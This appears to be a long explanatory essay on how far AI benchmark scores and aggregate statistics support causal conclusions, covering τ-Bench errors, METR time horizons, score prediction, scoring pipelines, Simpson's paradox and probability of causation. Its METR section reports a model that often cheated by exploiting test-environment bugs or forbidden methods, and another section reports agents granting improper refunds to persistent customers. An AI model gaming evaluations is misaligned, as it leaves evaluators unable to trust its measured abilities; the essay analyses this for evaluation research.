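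The errors are probably real, since a separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks and 20 of them were also on the list of 25. It is uncertain how the models would do on corrected versions, because tasks with complicated bookings may be harder both for agents to complete and for task writers to specify without mistakes. If the models scored 40% on the corrected tasks, as they did on the others, they would also score 40% on the whole benchmark. If correction closed only half of the gap, they would average 20.8% on those tasks and about 30% overall. Someone could find out by correcting the tasks and running the models again. An equally thorough search of the tasks that agents passed would show whether other errors inflate the 40%.

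### Similar scores with different failures

Real customers argue, so Kirgis and colleagues looked at the 13 error-free tasks in which the simulated customer is told to push for an exception to the policy. They counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

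An improper refund counts as a failed task, so Gemini 2.5 Flash presumably failed more often in other ways. The difference would matter to an airline. Persistent customers are like the trigger in world B, the case in which certain inputs always cause a failure, because they may become more common once people learn that persistence works. But the fourfold gap comes from one pair of fairly old models on 13 tasks, with a language model as the judge. It shows that models with similar scores can differ this much, but not that they usually do.

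Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to read logs as well as count passes. The first of three objections they answer is that designers should simply write better benchmarks. They agree in principle but doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer. The τ-Bench errors partly support this objection, since most are ordinary mistakes that a careful proofreader might have caught. Still, the researchers found them through the failed attempts.

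A second objection is that "a win is a win", because an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has shown ability, and separate tests can deal with safety. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour in use, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the tools or the setting. I think they are right about some shortcuts but not others. A programmer who discovers that a colleague has already fixed the bug has done her job well, and an agent that does the same at work deserves credit. But an agent that finds a benchmark's answers in a public repository could not use that shortcut on a company's own questions, because their answers are not there.

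The remaining objection is that logs are too long for people to read, so language models have to read them, someone has to check those models, and the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs. The two-worlds example supports the second point, since rerunning ten failed inputs settled a question that a million new runs could not.

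### How METR fits a time horizon

A score of 60% on an easy test may show less ability than a score of 20% on a hard one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to put tasks on a common scale, based on how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks, METR uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. There are over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

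METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. It can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β describes how steeply success declines. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. A model with the same horizon but β = 0.5 would reach 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less. Two models can therefore share a 50% horizon and differ a great deal in how far an employer could rely on them.

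The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The contractors are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might do it much faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

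A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the other half. METR reports a mix of the two. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved around a third, never solved around a third, and sometimes solved the rest.

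This makes a big difference to anyone deciding whether to try again. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks it sometimes solves. A user who gives it a task of this length has a 50% chance of success. If the first attempt fails, the chance that a second attempt at the same task succeeds is only about 17%. If the first succeeds, the chance is about 83%. With coin tosses it would be 50% in both cases. (The split is probably a little less clean than it looks, because a task with a true success rate of 90% would pass six times out of six about half the time.)

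### One model with three horizons

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how it scored the runs with cheating.

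| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. If the aim is to measure what the model can do by legitimate means, each estimate assumes something different about how it would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model would have failed all of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well as on other tasks of the same length. This also removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

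The legitimate horizon is therefore only partially identified. It could lie anywhere between the top and bottom rows, which differ by more than a factor of 20, and more runs of the same kind would not narrow that range. Even 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different evaluator might have obtained different figures from the same model.

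METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the two larger ones exceed 16 hours, the most it trusts its current tasks to measure. To judge the risk, it used the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

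### Predicting a missing score from other scores

It can be reasonable to estimate a model's missing benchmark score from other benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried to predict the missing ones. Only 2,604 cells of their table, or 23.3%, had a score.

Their method, BENCHPRESS, first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where a single point matters more. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing score as

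overall mean + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets account for some models being generally strong and some benchmarks being generally easy. The u's are the model's positions on two factors, and the v's are how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor. The program estimates all of these from the available scores. When the researchers varied the number of factors in a similar method, two factors gave the smallest errors.

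They also analysed the completed table directly and found two factors. The main one is general ability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The other runs from coding and long documents at one end to competition mathematics and web search at the other.

To test BENCHPRESS, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

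They also ran a stricter test that resembles a real forecast. For each of 27 models, they predicted scores using only data on models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 published scores, ten of the 21 errors would be zero, so the median would be the smallest of the other 11.

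BENCHPRESS contains no information about why models passed or failed. It works because models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, and new models have so far followed the same pattern. It is also about as accurate as anyone could expect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different evaluation software can shift a score by more than five points, so an error of 4.6 may come as much from the published scores as from the predictions.

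The predictions may not be reliable enough for every use, because some errors are much larger than the median. The researchers could also test them only against published scores, and a developer may be less inclined to publish a disappointing result. The unpublished scores could therefore be lower than predicted, and the test would not show it.

Safety may also be harder to predict than ability. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The typical correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, but the lowest, 0.62, was for a set of safety tests. One set of tests is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a model's safety from its math and coding scores.

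BENCHPRESS predicts benchmark scores from the pattern across them, but it doesn't predict how an intervention would change them. For example, training a model specifically for one benchmark could raise its score there without improving its other scores as much as the pattern suggests.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

All of this concerns predicting one benchmark from others that developers commonly report. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with performance on something outside the test that it is meant to indicate. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this for four well-known tests of common sense. These included WinoGrande, which has questions about which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to, and Physical IQA, which has questions about how to use everyday objects.

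They ran 23 openly available models from six families on these tests and on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character with outdated information believes. If the tests measure common sense, models that do well on them should also do well on the tasks. This was clearly true only of the task about false beliefs, where the correlation with WinoGrande was 0.88, and of TRIP, which is about the physical consequences of actions. On a task about what speakers imply, some correlations were negative.

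Someone using the tests to choose a model would often have chosen badly. A model's rank on a common-sense test and its rank on one of the tasks differed by six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the ranks of 23 models were shuffled at random.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict how an unfamiliar family of models would perform. They fitted a formula to five families and applied it to the sixth, first using only the models' size and their scores on tests unrelated to common sense, then adding their common-sense scores. They measured success with R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Adding the common-sense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. For sarcasm and for a task about reading people's attitudes, R² was negative both with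 and without those scores.

Researchers including Gevers and Daelemans had already published revised versions of all four tests, with questions removed or reworded. These did not predict the tasks any better, and the new version of WinoGrande predicted performance on false beliefs much less well, with a correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88. For τ-Bench too, removing bad questions makes the score a better record of performance on that test, but only a separate check can show whether it makes the score a better guide to anything else.

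The study does not show that benchmarks in general are poor predictors. The eight tasks are small. One has 31 questions, so chance alone would move a typical model's score by about nine points, which weakens any correlation. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general ability, none of the correlations remained statistically significant, but 23 models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The tasks are also multiple-choice tests rather than real work. But if scores often fail to predict results even on tests in the same format, a claim that they predict performance in an office or a hospital needs its own evidence.

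BENCHPRESS probably does so well and the common-sense tests so badly partly because they are judged by different measures. An error of five points is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it can change the order of models that are only a few points apart. Developers may also work at once on many of the abilities that popular benchmarks test, so those scores rise together, while hardly anyone trains a model to recognise implied meanings.

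### Scores that depend on the scoring script

To turn a model's answers into a percentage, evaluators must choose the prompt's wording, a limit on answer length, a rule for finding the answer in the model's text, and a way of adding up the results. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined these choices in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They found 15 kinds of fault, some of which moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

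GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the SecEval benchmark. The benchmark's script limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The script then searched the error messages for answer letters and occasionally found the right one by accident. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Another script stopped a model at the first line break, before it had answered. Correcting this and related settings raised that model's score by 85.9 points.

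A benchmark score can also use the wrong denominator, even when the number of questions is known. On one task of 1,000 questions, the scoring script could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, both of them correct. It left the unreadable answers out of the total and reported a score of 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with consistent settings, the model scored 70.9%.

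These are the extreme cases, and several affected only one model. For example, the choice between two common ways of scoring multiple-choice answers changed one model's score by 41 points, but the median change was under three points. Smaller changes can still reorder a leaderboard. When the researchers applied the same settings, as far as possible, to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

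As in the BENCHPRESS table, most of the variation had a common source, with a single factor accounting for 95% of it across 23 tasks. Yet two pairs of tasks meant to test the same skill ranked the models quite differently. This can happen because the common factor mostly reflects large differences between strong and weak models, while a ranking also depends on small differences between neighbours. A user who only wants to avoid a weak model can probably trust the table, but one choosing between the second and fourth models should first find out how the evaluators produced the scores.

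The new rankings are not necessarily the right ones. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings have defensible alternatives, and they studied whether scores are reliable, not whether the benchmarks measure skill at security work. They recommend that evaluators keep the models' raw answers, because anyone can then apply a different rule for reading or counting them without running the models again, which a published percentage alone doesn't allow.

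## How much about causes can be recovered from totals

Readers of a published table can seldom see the raw answers or reports behind it, so they have to reason from totals. Totals contain some information about causes. An analyst can sometimes get a definite answer by adding an assumption, but often she can get only a range, and sometimes that range rules out nothing.

### When the parts contradict the total

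A well-known study compared the success rates of open surgery and a less invasive procedure for treating kidney stones.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, yet treatment B did better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happened because patients with large stones did worse on either treatment, and doctors gave them treatment A more often. They made up three quarters of A's patients and less than a quarter of B's.

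To correct for this, we can estimate how each treatment would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones, so the adjusted success rates are

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%.

Adjusting for stone size turns B's lead of about five points into a lead of about five points for A. The adjustment works only if stone size was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's prospects. A company that gives its hardest tasks to its best AI agent could see the same reversal, with the best agent showing the lowest overall pass rate.

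An analyst should not always split the data as finely as she can. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains that, with the same numbers, she may need to use the totals in one case and the parts in another.

Suppose the same numbers as in the kidney-stone table came from a trial of two drugs, in which a coin toss decided who got which drug. The top row now contains patients whose blood pressure was normal a week later, and the second row those whose blood pressure was high. Drug B left 270 patients with normal blood pressure and drug A only 87. Since the coin toss made the two groups alike at the start, this difference is one of drug B's benefits. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave that benefit out, so the totals are the right comparison, and B is the better drug.

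Pearl's rule for deciding whether to split the data, the back-door criterion, requires a diagram of what affects what. In the simple case of one extra factor, an analyst should split the data by that factor if the treatment does not affect it and if splitting leaves the treatment's effect as the only link between treatment and outcome. Stone size meets both conditions if nothing else influenced the doctors' choice of treatment. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first because the drug affects it.

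Splitting the data by a factor can mislead even if the factor was fixed long before the treatment. If two unrelated hidden causes both influence the factor, splitting by it can create a false link between them. For example, two independent coin tosses become related once we know that at least one was tails, because a head on one then guarantees a tail on the other.

Adding more factors may not settle the matter either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. An analyst who keeps splitting the data until she likes the result can reach either conclusion. To choose between them, she needs to know something about how the data arose, which she can't learn from the table.

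### Foreign-born residents and illiteracy in 1930

The kidney-stone table at least had separate rows for small and large stones. Often an analyst knows how common a characteristic is in a population and how common an outcome is, but not how many people had both. Estimating that number from the totals is called ecological inference. Voting is a standard example, because officials know how many votes each candidate got in a district and roughly who lives there, but ballots are secret.

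Robinson used the 1930 American census in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) to show how badly inferences about individuals from group totals can go wrong. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Among states, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

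Figures from two states show how both could be true. They come from a data set that R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* prints in part. The data set covers white residents aged ten and over, according to its documentation, *forgnlit30*.

| | New Mexico | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| Illiterate, all residents | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Illiterate, foreign-born residents | 6.8% | 2.9% |
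| Illiterate, native-born residents | 7.7% | 0.3% |

Washington's share of immigrants was six times New Mexico's, and its illiteracy rate was about a tenth of New Mexico's. But within Washington, immigrants were ten times as likely to be illiterate as native-born residents. Immigrants tended to live in states where native-born residents could read, so the comparison between states mostly reflects where immigrants lived.

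Two variables can be strongly correlated across group averages even when they are almost uncorrelated across individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county figures to explain infant deaths, gives a small invented data set in which the correlation is 0.998 across group averages and −0.07 across individuals.

### Working out the possible range

Suppose we had only the first two rows for Washington. Out of every 10,000 residents, 1,882 were foreign-born and 79 were illiterate. The illiteracy rate among foreign-born residents must then lie between 0%, if none of the 79 was foreign-born, and 79/1,882, or 4.2%, if all of them were.

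This is the method of bounds, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953. If a group makes up a share x of the population and the overall rate of the outcome is y, the group's own rate w must satisfy

max(0, (y − (1 − x))/x) ≤ w ≤ min(1, y/x).

The left side is above zero only when the outcome is so common that people outside the group could not account for every case. Washington's true rate, 2.9%, is inside the range. But the same method puts the rate for native-born residents between 0% and 1%, so the totals don't even show which group had the higher illiteracy rate.

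The totals for New Mexico are less informative. Out of every 10,000 residents, 310 were foreign-born and 769 were illiterate. All of the immigrants could have been illiterate, or none of them, so their illiteracy rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a census already tries to count everybody. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) notes that these bounds need no assumptions about how the data arose but are usually wide.

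The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should first report the range that the data alone allow, and then show how much each further assumption narrows it, so that readers can decide which assumptions they believe. For immigrants in Washington, the result might look like this.

| Assumption | Illiteracy among foreign-born residents |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 4.2% |
| Immigrants were at least as likely to be illiterate as native-born residents | 0.8% to 4.2% |
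| The same, and at least 0.2% of native-born residents were illiterate | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Each group had the same illiteracy rate in Washington as in New Mexico | −35% |

In the second row, the lower limit rises to the state's overall rate, because the group with the higher rate must be at or above the average. In the third, about 16 of the 79 illiterate residents must be native-born, which leaves fewer who could be immigrants. The 0.2% could come from a survey, for example.

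The assumption in the last row is strong enough to give a single number. If f is the rate for foreign-born residents and n the rate for native-born residents, the two states provide two equations:

0.031f + 0.969n = 7.7%

0.188f + 0.812n = 0.8%.

Their only solution has f at about −35%, which is impossible, so the assumption must be false. But a false assumption can just as easily lead to a believable number, such as 5%, and then no one could detect the mistake from the totals.

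Even the mild assumption in the second row is risky. It holds in Washington but not in New Mexico, where immigrants were slightly less likely to be illiterate. An analyst who applied it there would conclude that at least 7.7% of immigrants were illiterate, when the true figure was 6.8%.

Assumptions about the direction of a relationship are easier to defend than assumptions about its size. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) builds on Manski's work with John Pepper to develop methods that rely on assumptions about direction. Researchers can also combine the bounds with a regression across many districts. When *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* tested this on data sets where the true proportion was known, the combined ranges were much narrower for most of them and still contained the true proportion. The comparison covered only data sets in which the two methods' ranges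 overlapped.

In Washington, the totals rule out an illiteracy rate of 10% among immigrants. Some researchers refuse to draw any conclusion about individuals from group totals, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026). Refusing is too cautious for Washington but about right for New Mexico. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely calculate how much their conclusions would change if their assumptions were somewhat wrong.

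### The excess fraction and the doubling of risk

Courts often have to decide whether exposure to something harmful caused one person's later illness. The evidence may consist mainly of illness rates in two groups.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 similar people who were not exposed. The relative risk, or RR, is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, so here it is 3. If the exposed group had not been exposed, we would have expected about 100 cases, so 200 of its 300 cases are excess cases. With p₁ for the risk with exposure and p₀ for the risk without it, the excess fraction is

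(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR,

which gives two thirds in this example.

When the relative risk is 2, the excess fraction is one half. An American civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so lawyers and judges came to treat a doubling of the risk as the threshold for proving causation. In 1994 the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused a person's disease. According to the law blog Tortini, defense lawyers quickly began treating this as a requirement for claimants.

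The best-known ruling of this kind is the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). The families of children born with limb defects claimed that the drug Bendectin, which the mothers had taken during pregnancy, had caused the defects. The Supreme Court set a new standard for scientific testimony and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit, which excluded the families' expert evidence on causation (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). The court read California law as requiring a relative risk greater than 2 when a claimant relies on epidemiological studies to prove what caused an individual injury. A later court quoted the rule in a case about the diabetes drug Actos and bladder cancer, where the studies met the threshold with hazard ratios (a measure similar to relative risk) from 2.54 to 6.97.

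Even if a court is willing to hold someone liable on a percentage alone, the excess fraction may be the wrong percentage to use. Whether a court should ever do so is a separate dispute.

### Why the excess fraction can be too low

The probability of causation is the probability that a person who was exposed and fell ill would not have fallen ill without the exposure. In the late 1980s the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the excess fraction need not equal this probability, even in a perfect study. The excess fraction is based on how many more people fell ill, which can differ from how many people the exposure made ill.

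One reason is that an exposure can bring forward an illness that would have come anyway. Suppose that, of 1,000 unexposed people, 100 develop a disease in their fifties, 100 in their sixties and 100 in their seventies. In 1,000 similar people who are exposed, every case appears ten years earlier. By age 80, 300 people in each group have fallen ill, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero. Yet each of the 300 exposed patients lost ten years of health to the exposure.

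Later editions of the manual for judges mention this problem of acceleration. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues that acceleration does not undermine the doubling rule, because researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. In the example, this helps with the cases among exposed people in their forties, which stand out because unexposed people of that age have none. But among people in their fifties, 100 of the 900 exposed people who are still healthy fall ill, compared with 100 of 1,000 unexposed people. The relative risk for that decade is only 1.1, even though exposure brought forward all 100 of the exposed group's cases in it.

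The other reason is that an exposure may harm some people and protect others. The excess is the number harmed minus the number protected, so it is smaller than the number harmed. The chemical that raised cases from 100 to 300 could have worked in either of these ways.

| Out of 1,000 people | No one protected | As many protected as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ill only if exposed | 200 | 300 |
| Ill either way | 100 | 0 |
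| Ill only if not exposed | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy either way | 700 | 600 |
| Total ill if exposed | 300 | 300 |
| Total ill if not exposed | 100 | 100 |

In the first column, exposure caused 200 of the 300 illnesses among exposed people, so the probability of causation is 0.67. In the second, it caused all 300, so the probability is 1. A randomized trial would give the same results in both cases, however many people it included. The failing system that may or may not have had a trigger presents a similar problem.

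Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general limits for randomised data:

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

With risks of 30% and 10%, the lower limit is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and the upper limit is 0.3/0.3, or 1. They also prove that no one can narrow these limits without adding data or assumptions. The reasoning is the same as for illiteracy in Washington. We know how many people would fall ill with exposure and how many would without it, but not how many would fall ill either way. A census taker could ask an immigrant whether he can read, but nobody can observe the same person both exposed and not exposed.

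The lower limit on the probability of causation is the excess fraction, as long as the exposure raises the overall risk. So a relative risk above 2 shows that causation was more likely than not, provided the two groups were comparable. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation was less likely than not. With a relative risk of 1.5 and a low overall risk, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1, so the figures alone neither prove nor disprove the claimant's case against the company.

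If the exposure never protects anybody, the lower limit is the exact answer. This assumption, called monotonicity, is often plausible for a poison and less so for a medicine. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, consider it perhaps too strong. A trial can disprove it, for instance if the exposed group does better overall, but can never confirm that nobody benefited.

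Benfluorex, a drug prescribed in France for diabetes and widely used to suppress appetite, shows how wide the range can be with real data. The authorities withdrew it after it was linked to heart-valve disease. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) cites a study of more than a million diabetic patients that found a relative risk of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. If users and non-users were otherwise comparable, the lower limit on the probability of causation for a patient like those in the study would be 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.75. The upper limit would be 1. A larger study would reduce the uncertainty about the lower limit but not the gap between the two limits.

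### Narrowing the range with other data

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show that combining two sources of data can let us answer a question that we couldn't answer from either alone. In it, Mr A died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The relative risk is 1.14 and the excess fraction is 12.5%, so the claim would fail under the doubling rule.

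Outside the trial, patients chose whether to take the drug. Half took it, and 2 of every 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who declined it. Combined with the trial, these figures imply that the drug caused every death among the patients who took it, so the probability of causation is 1. The figures make the drug look protective only when the trial is left out. The trial implies that 28 of every 2,000 such patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 1,000 who declined it account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the 1,000 who took it would have died without it.

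This happens because terminally ill patients in the example avoid the drug. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce a striking result, and the calculation assumes that both studies sampled the same population and had no sampling error. Still, the example shows that the excess fraction can be 12.5% even when it is certain that the drug was to blame.

More detail about the people in a trial can also narrow the range. In an example from Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 36% of patients recover with a treatment and 18% without it, so the probability that the treatment caused a treated patient's recovery is between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the researchers also recorded a characteristic that half the patients have. Among those with it, the treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60%, and among the rest it lowers recovery from 24% to 12%. For a treated patient who recovered and has the characteristic, the range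 becomes 0.8 to 1. For one who lacks it, the range is 0 to 1. Even if nobody knows which group the patient belongs to, the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because in the overall figures the harm to one group had offset part of the benefit to the other.

Information about how a treatment works can lower the upper limit. In another of their examples, 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without it, so the range is 0.6 to 1. Suppose aspirin can help only by triggering some intermediate step in the body, and researchers record whether that step occurred. In a quarter of the patients who recovered on aspirin, it did not occur. Aspirin could hardly have cured those patients, so the upper limit falls to 0.76. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where researchers know only part of how a cause produces its effect.

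### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A person deciding what to do next may not need any of these limits. *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts* (Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg, 2014) distinguishes between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Their work with other collaborators illustrates the distinction with a woman, Ann, who has a headache. If Ann asks whether to take aspirin, she is asking about the effects of a cause, and she can use the trial results directly. If she is like the patients in the trial, she has a 30% chance of recovery with aspirin and a 12% chance without it.

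If Ann has taken the aspirin and recovered, and asks whether the aspirin was responsible, she is asking about the cause of an effect. She doesn't know whether she would have recovered without it, and from the same trial she can conclude only that the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 0.6 and 1. John Stuart Mill observed in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study than the causes of effects.

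Most judgements about future risk concern the effects of causes. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs to know how much harm to expect with and without it, but not which past injuries it caused. If the chemical in the earlier example remains in use, every additional 1,000 people exposed will suffer about 200 more illnesses than they would have without it, whether or not it also protects some of them. Someone seeking compensation for an injury does need to know whether the product caused it, as does anyone deciding whom to blame.

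For each event, editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. This is a question about the cause of a particular effect, and the editors can draw on details of the story, such as what a chatbot wrote and when, as well as group rates. But readers use the total number of incidents to judge future risk, and for that they would need the rate of harm among comparable people who did not use the system, which the database does not collect.

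Both questions also require deciding what "without it" means. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg describe lawsuits in which American authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could have argued that smoking saved money because smokers die earlier. Courts usually refused to hear this defence and made a policy choice to compare the real world with one in which people lived just as long but were healthier. A similar choice arises if someone harms himself after a conversation with a chatbot. Without the chatbot, he might have talked to a friend, used a search engine or spoken to nobody. The chatbot could have made things worse than talking to a friend would have, but better than speaking to nobody.

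## Choosing which past cases to count

Anyone who uses group rates to judge a future risk must choose a group. Every case belongs to many groups, and their rates usually differ. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

### One deployment and several risks

In an invented example, a register lists 1,000 past deployments of AI agents and records which ones led to a serious incident within a year. A company now plans to let an agent from a developer called Alder pay invoices without human approval.

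| Past deployments | Number | With a serious incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| From Alder | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Paying invoices | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| No human approval | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| All three features | 5 | 0 | 0% |

All of these rates are correct. Alder's sales staff would quote 2.5% and a cautious insurer would quote 12%, and using the insurer's rate could make the premium almost five times as high.

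In 1935, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic advice to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, 2021). This rules out the 5% figure, because narrower classes are available. But it does not help the insurer choose between developer, task and human approval, because none of those classes lies inside another. The class with all three features is narrower, but it contains only five deployments, too few for reliable statistics.

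Reichenbach advised against forming any judgement in such cases. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, thinks that if a case belongs to one class with a rate of 40% and another with a rate of 60%, and we have no other relevant frequencies, it can be reasonable to conclude that the probability is somewhere between the two. But two features that each raise a risk may raise it further together, so the rate for cases with both may lie outside that range.

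*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses an example by the philosopher Renée Bolinger in which the range of estimates from different reference classes is far off. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators were scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 99% if we class him as a spectator, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a scout. But Alfred must have paid, because otherwise the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be 11 different people.

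The answer follows from these figures, though Roth and Tolbert treat it as open. Only one of the ten people who paid was not a scout. Two Canadians paid, so at least one of them was a scout, and that can only be Alfred. The probability that he failed to pay is therefore zero, which is below all three rates. Anyone who uses only one class will miss this, because it depends on combining the totals.

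A narrow class can also be worthless if someone has put it together to get a particular answer. Thorn describes such classes, for example the new deployment plus the 50 past ones that had incidents. That class is small and includes the new deployment, but its incident rate is at least 98% only because someone chose the past deployments for having had incidents.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining probability differently does not remove the problem. If a probability is a frequency, it depends on which class of cases we count. If it is the share of equally possible cases, as in the classical definition, it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence we include. If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, it depends on which features we treat as part of the set-up. If it is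 a person's degree of belief, and any consistent beliefs are acceptable, the problem disappears, but the probability no longer gives the insurer any guidance. If those beliefs have to match frequencies, she again has to choose which frequencies to use.

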